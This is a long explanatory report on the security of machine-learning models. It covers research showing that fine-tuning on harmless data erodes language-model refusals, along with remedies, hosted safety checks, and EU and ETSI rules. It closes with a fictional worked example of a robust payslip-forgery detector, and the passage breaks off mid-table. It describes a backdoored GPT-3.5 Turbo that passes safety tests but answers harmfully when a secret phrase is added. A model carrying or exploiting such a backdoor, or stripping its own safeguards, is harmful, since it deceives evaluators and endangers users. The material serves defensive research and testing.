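For Llama, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. A learning rate of 0.00005 and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. TRL's default learning rate is 0.00002, while the default in Transformers is 0.00005. TRL's default batch is eight examples per processor, smaller than any batch in these tests, so keeping the default settings does not necessarily limit the damage.

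For both models and all the harmless datasets, fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories.

### Newer models and different settings

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' benchmark. They trained on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes and compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W that it adapts, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

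W′ = W + s · BA

The scaling factor s is fixed. B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, which restricts how the model can change. To see what else the models lost, the researchers also gave them MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers to each question:

| Model and method | Harmful answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
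|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The problem persists in newer models. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 training steps, and both models then answered most of the harmful requests. The rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023 because Guo and colleagues used a different judge and counted every answer it labeled unsafe.

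Some of these settings were harsh. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a developer who tested general ability would probably have rejected the model anyway. The Qwen result with 100 examples is more worrying for ordinary users because its MMLU score fell by less than five points, which is easy to miss, while the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

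Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues made versions of both models that initially gave no harmful answers on the benchmark. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version that had received 256 safety examples gave harmful answers 85.7% of the time, and the version that had received about 10,000 safety examples gave them 59.6% of the time.

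*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. The study used TRL's trainer and LoRA to fine-tune three models, each with between one and three billion weights, on medical, legal and financial data, then tested them on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Among the models with safety training, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medical data.

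Paramkusham initially found a collapse in one model, Llama 3.2 1B, but a scoring error caused it. The scoring program searched for refusal phrases, some of which contained a straight apostrophe. When a refusal had a curly apostrophe instead, the program missed it and counted the answer as harmful. Correcting this cut the model's measured rate of harmful answers several-fold. The corrected program still cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one that contains no refusal phrase.

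The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect a model's safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on Dolly answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings. Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without instruction training. If they used those versions, the models refused fewer unsafe requests before fine-tuning, and the high rates are weaker evidence of what happens when developers start from a chat model.

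The same researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did far less damage than training on the answers in the datasets. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from answers whose content or style is new to the model, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

Both of Guo and colleagues' models gave slightly fewer harmful answers after LoRA training on 100 examples, so Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) go too far when they write, in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, that fine-tuning for a task "inevitably compromises safety". But a developer has no reliable way to predict whether fine-tuning will make harmful answers more or less common. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from those with eight billion weights or fewer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are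 equally fragile.

### Whether the refusals are erased

The fine-tuned models seem to keep much of their ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues made their damaged Llama models begin each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and then let them continue. The rate of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. A fixed opening gives the models no information about which requests are harmful, so they must still have had some tendency to refuse once they had started.

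Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage of the model's calculation, which turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. They copied the final layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one and restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing at the first word. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because almost nothing happens after the final layer except the conversion of its output into word probabilities. Copying that output would therefore restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

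### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix harmful requests and suitable refusals into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The rate of harmful answers was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The extra training cost was small, but even the lowest rate was more than three times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. They did not measure how the mixture affected the model's usefulness.

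When Paramkusham mixed in safety data, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and by up to 45 in individual cases. The choice of data may explain this. The data came from conversations in which people had picked the better of two answers, and the better answer is not always a refusal.

Timing may also matter. Guo and colleagues added explicit refusals after the harmless fine-tuning had finished. Ten refusal examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% in models trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same in models trained on 5,000. Llama's scores on general tests mostly changed little, but one version lost 10.6 points on the yes-or-no test BoolQ. The general tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so they are unlikely to show whether the repaired models had also started to refuse harmless requests.

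Another approach puts safety into the loss itself:

L = L_task + λ · L_safety

L_safety is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right refusals, and λ sets the weight of this term. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes this kind of weighting as common but objects that it controls only an average. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 harmful requests, so its average loss, −ln 0.5, is 0.69. After fine-tuning, the probability is 0.6 on 95 requests and 0.02 on the other five. The average loss improves slightly to 0.68, but the model will almost always answer those five requests. The paper instead limits how often safety gets worse on individual examples, and in its experiments this led to fewer such regressions than the weighted loss.

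### Limiting changes to the weights

LoRA had the best results in Guo and colleagues' comparison, with very little loss on MMLU. It also needs less memory than full fine-tuning, so many developers already use it. But its protection weakened as the data grew, and with 5,000 examples Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. An optimiser designed to make the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights helped less. With 100 examples, Llama still answered 63.3% of the harmful requests and Qwen answered 32.7%.

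*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. It found that fine-tuning Llama-2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, film reviews or code made them less safe. It then adapted several existing methods for helping models keep old skills while learning new ones.

Carefully selecting harmless training data only partly protected the model's refusals. Guo and colleagues used an existing method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should interfere least with refusals. After training on those examples, Llama still answered 52.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 chosen at random.

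### Testing again, and what the library does by default

Because the results vary so much, testing the finished model on harmful requests is the most dependable precaution. Runs with the same settings can differ by random seed, so a developer should test the exact model that users will get, not an earlier run. Reading some of the answers would also catch errors like the missed apostrophes.

Such a test can still miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added a secret phrase to the instructions, the rate rose to 63.3%. A developer who fine-tunes on trusted data has less reason to worry about backdoors than one who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model.

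Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that open-source developers could build trainers that mix in safety data by default. TRL 1.12.0 does not do this. It uses LoRA only when the developer passes an adapter configuration, and it has no built-in refusal test. Other fine-tuning libraries may have different defaults.

### What hosted services check

Some companies fine-tune models on their own computers for customers who upload training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service, describe automatic checks that TRL lacks:

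| | TRL | OpenAI | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | None | Yes, according to Qi and colleagues in 2023 | Yes; harmful data stops the job |
| Test of the finished model | None | 13 categories of harm | Four: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm |
| If the model fails | Not applicable | OpenAI blocks deployment | Microsoft blocks deployment and does not charge for the training |

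*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety without triggering tools that look for toxic text. Screening the data therefore does little to protect well-meaning customers, whose examples are already harmless, and testing the finished model is more useful.

Neither company's test replaces the developer's own testing. Both use fixed thresholds, so a model can refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning and still pass. Microsoft's four categories do not include malware or fraud, where Qi and colleagues found some of the greatest damage. OpenAI's list includes instructions for illegal acts, but the company tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

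The tests can also wrongly reject models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed, although a model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed earlier. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, so the fault was probably in the check.

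OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions will stop working on 14 January. Customers who move to a downloaded model and TRL will have to replace OpenAI's safety test with their own.

### What developers expect

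Fraser and colleagues write that most well-intentioned developers are "likely unaware" that fine-tuning has made their model less safe, but cite no survey or interviews. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who trusts the original model's safety too much while building a chatbot for schools. None of the fine-tuning experiments measured what developers believed, so they cannot show how many developers expect a model to stay safe after fine-tuning.

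In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had run every training prompt through OpenAI's moderation tool but still got occasional violent or discriminatory answers from the model. The developer suspected that the tool had missed abusive material in the data. That may be right, but the experiments suggest that fine-tuning on clean data could also have led to such answers.

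Model descriptions could provide better evidence. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 Hugging Face models derived from four small language models, narrowed these to about 1,300, and used a language model to check whether each description contained safety information. This measures only what developers write, and a developer who knows about the problem may still leave it out.

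## What official guidance and law ask of model developers

No framework or fine-tuning library requires developers to test a model against attacks. Official guidance, technical standards and law can push them to do so, and all three have changed since the Microsoft interviews of 2020. In their paper on those interviews, Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with Microsoft's process for securing ordinary software and listed twelve gaps.

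### The Security Development Lifecycle

In July 2001, the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software. It exploited an error in a single line of code that ran by default, so server owners were exposed even if they hadn't switched anything on. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while its programmers and security experts fixed known security bugs. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) grew out of that work.

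Microsoft divides the SDL into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Training comes before them and incident response after. Each phase has checks that all the company's development teams must carry out.

Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. These comparisons come from Microsoft's own staff, and the products differed in other ways, so the Security Development Lifecycle may not explain the whole reduction. By 2020, 122 organisations had adopted some form of the process.

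### The twelve gaps

The table lists the gaps and how far later work has filled them. Several entries refer to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a voluntary European standard.

| Stage | Missing in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A shared catalogue of attacks | Filled by MITRE ATLAS |
| Development | Secure coding guidance for machine learning | Partly filled by official guidance and PyTorch's longer security policy |
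| Development | Tools that analyse code and running models | Libraries can attack trained models; tools that predict such weaknesses from code are still scarce |
| Development | Audit records and logs | ETSI requires both |
| Development | Detection methods that analysts can share | ETSI recommends monitoring but sets no shared format |
| Before deployment | Automatic attack tests in the release process | Some hosted fine-tuning services run safety tests; the frameworks do not |
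| Before deployment | Red teaming (authorised attacks by an independent team) | Common at large AI companies; ETSI recommends independent testers |
| Before deployment | Transparency centres, where outsiders can inspect a product | Mostly unfilled; ETSI does not ask for them |
| Under attack | A way to track and score vulnerabilities | Works for software bugs but not for wrong predictions |
| Under attack | Incident response plans | ETSI requires a tested plan |
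| Under attack | Forensics | Better records of training data, but no settled method |
| Under attack | Ways to repair a model | Mostly unfilled |

The clearest success is the catalogue of attacks. Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to register attacks on models in ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE instead built a companion catalogue, now called ATLAS, which began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and others. Like ATT&CK, it sorts techniques by the attacker's goal, so analysts who know ATT&CK can look up unfamiliar attacks, such as data poisoning, in a familiar layout. It also describes real cases and possible defences.

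Progress on secure coding has been slower. In 2020, TensorFlow was the only framework with consolidated guidance on traditional attacks and links to tools for adversarial testing. Kumar and colleagues proposed grading advice by the consequences of a failure. In their example, an outdated random-number function is unsafe for protecting secrets but good enough for numbering the processes in an operating system. By the same reasoning, an ordinary image classifier could be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a door lock. Kumar and colleagues also wanted examples of compliant and non-compliant code. The ETSI standard contains no code, so developers have to work out what its provisions mean for a training script.

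Kumar and colleagues suggested testing logs by running the attacks that would harm the organisation most and checking that each one leaves a trace. ETSI requires companies that run AI systems to log system and user actions, but does not require this check. A company could therefore discover only after an attack that its logs omit the inputs it needs to examine.

Vulnerability tracking barely covers wrong predictions, since the frameworks' policies do not treat them as vulnerabilities. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register weaknesses in models too, but admitted that it was unclear how to score them. The number of entries would also be a problem, since nearly every image classifier with ordinary training would need one.

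Repairing a model is also harder than repairing other software. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users manipulated it, but a developer may be unable to do the same with a model that already runs on customers' devices. Retraining may not help either, because adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another.

Microsoft (2026) has begun to extend the SDL to AI. It lists six areas: threat modelling, observability, protection of AI memory, the identity and permissions of AI agents, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Observability could help with logging and detection, and shutdown mechanisms with incident response. Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area "in the coming months". Its announcement discusses poisoning but does not mention adversarial examples.

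### Guidance from NIST and the cyber agencies

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its US counterpart, CISA, and partner agencies in other countries published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on somebody else's model. The agencies advise providers to include attacks on the model in their threat modelling and to release it only after a security evaluation. They also advise providers to treat model files from third parties as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them.

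The agencies would prefer the most secure setting to be the only one. Where users need a choice, the agencies advise making the default broadly secure against common threats. PyTorch's restricted loader follows this advice. The advice is harder to apply to training, where no single setting is secure against every attacker.

NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024) adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It recommends that developers check their data for signs of poisoning, record where the data came from, protect the model's weights, and include adversarial samples in the training and test data. However, NIST does not specify an attack, a number of samples or an accuracy to reach. A developer could follow the advice by adding some FGSM images and still produce a network that fails against stronger attacks.

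The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is a reference work and imposes no duties on developers. It identifies three main kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up under testing: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether any permitted change to an input would alter the answer. Each defence reduces accuracy, increases computing time or does both.

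The UK government published its code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It is voluntary, like the NIST documents and the 2023 guidelines, and none of them sets a minimum robust accuracy.

### The ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, based an international document on the UK code. The first version, announced in April 2025, has 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions covering five stages of an AI system's life (ETSI, 2025). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the full standard, released that December, builds on both the UK code and the 2023 guidelines.

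Members' national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption does not make it law. A company can still bind itself to follow it, for example in a contract with a customer. The standard does not cover developers whose systems are only for academic research.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer who claims to follow the standard has to do the following, among other things:

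- Record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it.
- Publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampering.
- Repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use.
- Test every model for security before releasing it to others.
- Tell the companies that run the system about any security threats they have identified but cannot resolve.

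Recording the source helps because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. ETSI recommends recording at least each item's source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a website was poisoned, the developer can check whether any training data came from it.

ETSI's main provision on robustness requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It does not name an attack, a perturbation limit or a minimum accuracy. ETSI cannot have meant the requirement literally, because it acknowledges elsewhere that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place. A literal reading would rule out every known image classifier, since even the best CIFAR-10 network gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong.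 A separate ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

A developer could also follow the provision on threat modelling and still overlook adversarial examples, because it does not include them in its sample list of attacks to consider. The list consists of data poisoning and two privacy attacks, which reveal information about the training data.

The duty to report unresolved threats could do more to correct false beliefs about robustness. If a developer finds that projected gradient descent reduces a classifier's accuracy to zero and has no remedy, the developer must tell the company that runs the classifier, which must tell its users. But the duty helps only if somebody has tested the classifier against such an attack, or at least recognised the threat.

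### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems, deals directly with attacks on models. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the older safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

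The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. It uses these terms differently from machine-learning research. Its passage on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests remedies such as backup systems, while adversarial examples and data poisoning come under cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

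Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics, but it does not mention cybersecurity, the category that includes adversarial examples. A benchmark for robustness in the Act's sense might therefore test for camera faults and leave out attacks. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, they must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, so customers should receive some information about attacks. Neither article sets a minimum score or a standard test.

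Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In practice, these are the most capable models. A company that fine-tunes a small language model for customer support would not normally have this duty.

### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The updated text of *Article 15* still requires an "appropriate level" of robustness.

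If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules take effect, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with an easily fooled product therefore has some reason to launch it early and leave it unchanged. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

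The amendment also allows the Commission to limit requirements, including those in Article 15, for Annex I products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It moves machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

The standards can define "appropriate" in terms a provider can check. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies writing the standards, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

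CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also known as prEN 18282, is the draft standard on attacks on AI systems. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, which lists publication for 12 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must review a standard after publication before providers who follow it can receive a presumption of compliance. If the January date holds, the Commission's review and companies' adaptation must fit into less than 11 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

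The CEN and CENELEC draft covers five kinds of problem: poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For each, it has sections on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Its section on adversarial testing covers which attacks are relevant and what the attacker is assumed to know. A later section covers acceptance criteria.

The draft does not cover conventional computer security. It would therefore apply to a downloaded model with a backdoor, but a model file that runs malicious code would probably fall under other standards.

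### Secure defaults and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Unlike the AI Act, it has an explicit rule on defaults. Based on a risk assessment, manufacturers must sell products in a "secure by default configuration", unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8*, which reproduces the Act's final provisions. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026.

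The rule is a strong reason to leave `weights_only` on in a commercial program that loads other people's models. It is a much weaker reason to make adversarial training the default, because the duty depends on the product's risks and a general training tool has no particular attacker to defend against. A company that sells face-recognition locks would find it harder to justify a default configuration that doesn't protect against adversarial images.

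The manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but they cannot be fined under the Act.

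PyTorch probably fits this category, since a non-profit foundation supports it and users pay nothing. TensorFlow, Keras and JAX are less clear. Google gives them away, but it also sells cloud computing that runs all three, and the Act treats offering a free software platform as a sign of commercial activity if the provider intends to make money from other services through it. However, stewards can include companies that publish open-source software in a business context, so Google could reasonably claim to be one, though a regulator could reasonably reject that claim.

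The Act also defines a vulnerability more broadly than the frameworks do. Its definition includes any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which could cover a classifier that is easy to fool. This would matter mostly to the company selling the finished product, which must also take due care when it builds in open-source components.

### Who carries the responsibility

These texts place most of the burden on whoever supplies the finished system:

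| | ETSI standard (voluntary) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework maintainer | No specific role | No duty under Article 15 for the framework itself | A steward's light duties, or a manufacturer's if the supply is commercial |
| Model developer | Design for attacks, test, document, report unresolved threats | Article 15 in full if it is the system's provider | Manufacturer's duties if it sells a product containing the model |
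| Deployer | Test before deployment, keep logs, pass on updates and warnings | Follow the instructions and monitor the system | None merely for using a product |

A framework is most naturally seen as a tool for building an AI system, not as an AI system itself. The AI Act requires a provider to make a written agreement with suppliers of tools and components so that the provider gets the information it needs to comply. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The provider of a high-risk system built with PyTorch must therefore meet Article 15 without this help from PyTorch's maintainers. In 2026, the European Union added fines for suppliers and providers who break the rules on these agreements.

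A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or adapts another system to a high-risk use. If a company turns a general language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, Article 15 applies to that company. The company cannot pass the duty back to the model's developer by saying it expected the model to be secure, though the developer may have to cooperate.

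For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the provider responsible for the result, regardless of the library used to train the model. Many interviewees left that responsibility to somebody else.

### A requirement without a definition

Critics object that Article 15 makes providers responsible for robustness without defining it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a practical guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms.

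That guide also shows how much freedom the wording leaves. One of the practices it links to Article 15 is containerisation, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different computers. This may help a system perform consistently, but it does not make the network any harder to fool with an adversarial image. A provider could adopt many such measures without ever testing its system against an attack.

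Even a provider that runs an adversarial test could choose an attack that makes the model seem more robust than it is, such as the 20-step attack that made label smoothing look like a strong defence. If the law does not say how strong the attack must be, an inspector has little basis for rejecting the result.

The main argument against a fixed robustness threshold is that the right test depends on the use. CEN and CENELEC write in their draft that a measure's effectiveness depends on the data, the model and the environment, and that nobody can eliminate every risk. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. A fixed threshold would make little sense because no single perturbation limit suits every kind of input. A number written into law would also become outdated as attacks improved, and it would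 give developers a reason to train for the official test.

This reply is a good argument against one pass mark for all systems, but it does not justify leaving the choice of test unexplained. A regulator could require every provider to state what the attacker can know and change, which attacks the provider ran, and what accuracy remained. The developers of a loan model and a door lock would give different answers, and an expert could check both. The CEN and CENELEC draft seems to move in this direction, with sections on attacker knowledge, acceptance criteria and documentation. It is also intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. Because providers may justify alternatives, much will depend on whether inspectors have the expertise to recognise a weak test.

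## A secure training procedure, worked through

Suppose a small lender asks loan applicants to upload their payslips, and some applicants forge them. Three engineers download a pretrained image network and fine-tune it to classify each payslip as genuine or forged. The lender and all the figures for its documents, costs and results are fictional.

### The threat model

The team begins by listing who could attack the system and how:

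| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | The uploaded image | Get a forged payslip accepted |
| Applicant whose earlier forgery passed | A payslip that the lender later uses as a "genuine" training example | Make similar forgeries easier to pass |
| Publisher of the base network | The weights file | Run code on the team's computers or plant a backdoor |
| Publisher of public training data | Images and labels | Plant a backdoor |

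*Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026) describes three common ways to forge a document image: copying text within the page, pasting text from another page, and adding new text. An applicant can do any of these and then slightly change the pixels to hide the forgery from the network. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) tested such changes on existing detectors of edited images. The F1 score of one detector, AutoSAM, fell by an average of 0.378 to 0.400. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately the detector marks the edited area.

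Applicants learn only whether the lender accepted their payslip, and they do not have the finished weights. But they can download the same base network and practise attacks on it, so the team tests against a white-box attacker.

The team also needs a limit on the size of the changes. In the closest published case, *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They judged that changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value were invisible on screen and that changes of 16/255 began to show. The team chooses 8/255, because a loan officer may look at the payslip too. This limit does not cover larger changes in places where nobody looks, such as the margin.

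### Recording and loading the files

Before opening a downloaded file, the team records its web address, the date and its SHA-256 hash, a type of checksum. The training script recalculates the hash and stops if it has changed. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash, so this check should detect tampering that happens after the download, but not before it.

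The team then loads the weights in PyTorch's restricted mode, inside a container with no network access and no customer data. The container limits the damage if a malicious file gets past the restrictions. Neither measure detects a backdoor in the weights. The team can reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by choosing a publisher it has reason to trust.

The team keeps a more detailed record of the training data, noting each image's source and date, who chose its label and why, so that it can later remove everything from a poisoned source. The data consist of 10,000 synthetic forgeries, 2,000 real ones and 28,000 genuine payslips from the lender's files. Large public collections of forged documents have been scarce, which is why the 2026 paper on generating tampered documents includes about 2.8 million synthetic ones.

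### Screening the data

The most dangerous images are probably old forgeries that the lender accepted. They look genuine and are labelled that way, so an engineer who checks them by eye will probably agree with the label. The team therefore uses a payslip as a genuine example only if the employer or the applicant's bank records confirmed the figures.

The team also removes duplicates, looks for unusual patterns that occur mostly with one label, and checks 500 random images by hand. If 250 of the 40,000 images were poisoned, the sample would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one. With 50, the chance would be about 47%. The team does not know how many poisoned images a backdoor in its network would need, so it cannot treat either number as safe. The check also works only if the engineer recognises a poisoned image, and they could miss a faint backdoor pattern.

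Screening should also cover unintentional problems. *VeriOrigin* (2026) used forged documents whose edited fields covered 0.02% to 5.3% of the page, with a median of 0.8%. If the team shrank a whole page to 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest of these fields would cover about ten pixels. The team therefore crops each payslip to the box with the pay figures, so the network cannot detect a false employer's name elsewhere on the page.

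*ADCD-Net* (Wong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors of forged documents are not robust enough even to ordinary image degradation. It adds compressed and blurred copies to the training data, which should help with poor scans but does not replace testing against an attacker.

### Choosing the training method

The lender receives 20,000 payslips a month. The team assumes that 200 are forged and that 20 of those also contain adversarial changes. Reviewing a genuine payslip that the network has flagged costs £5, and missing a forgery costs £4,000. Trial runs produce these estimates:

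| Monthly result | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payslips flagged | 396 of 19,800 | 1,188 of 19,800 |
| Ordinary forgeries missed | 18 of 180 | 27 of 180 |
| Attacked forgeries missed | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Cost of errors | £153,980 | £145,940 |

Adversarial training saves about £8,000 a month, before the extra computing cost. It breaks even if the network catches about half of the attacked forgeries, so the team sets the minimum robust accuracy at 50%.

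The decision depends on an attack rate that nobody knows. If 16 forgeries a month contained adversarial changes instead of 20, ordinary training would be cheaper. Adversarial training could also reduce accuracy more on documents than on photographs, because the traces of a careful forgery may be smaller than 8/255. The team has to measure the loss in accuracy on its own payslips.

### Why a weak attack makes a network look robust

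An attack fails either because the network is robust or because the attack searched badly. A common cause of bad searches is gradient masking, which made label smoothing look like a strong defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains the difference by how far the image is from the boundary where the network's answer changes. Robust networks have a boundary further from the image, while in a masked network it can be as close as before, but the gradient no longer points towards it.

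*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. Rounding the pixel values leaves no useful gradient. Random changes to the input make the gradient different each time. A very long calculation can make the gradient enormous or shrink it to almost nothing.

Mahmood and colleagues found gradient masking in networks that had no defence at all. Their task was similar to the team's, with two classes and scanned paper, and the networks became extremely confident. For one filled-in mark, a network gave a score of 49.2 to "marked" and −48.6 to "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to 0. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the two scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer:

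(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

Every gradient calculated from this one is also zero, so the gradients give the attack no direction in which to move the pixels. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the problem to 32-bit numbers and to TF32, a faster and less precise format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on many Nvidia processors. Turning TF32 off made training about ten times slower and did not fully solve the problem.

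They solved it by changing the attack's loss to the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Its gradient with respect to the scores is always (−1, 1), however confident the network is. This is how one of their networks, a ResNet-20, did against the same attack with each loss:

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy with the usual loss | Accuracy with the score difference |
|---|---|---|
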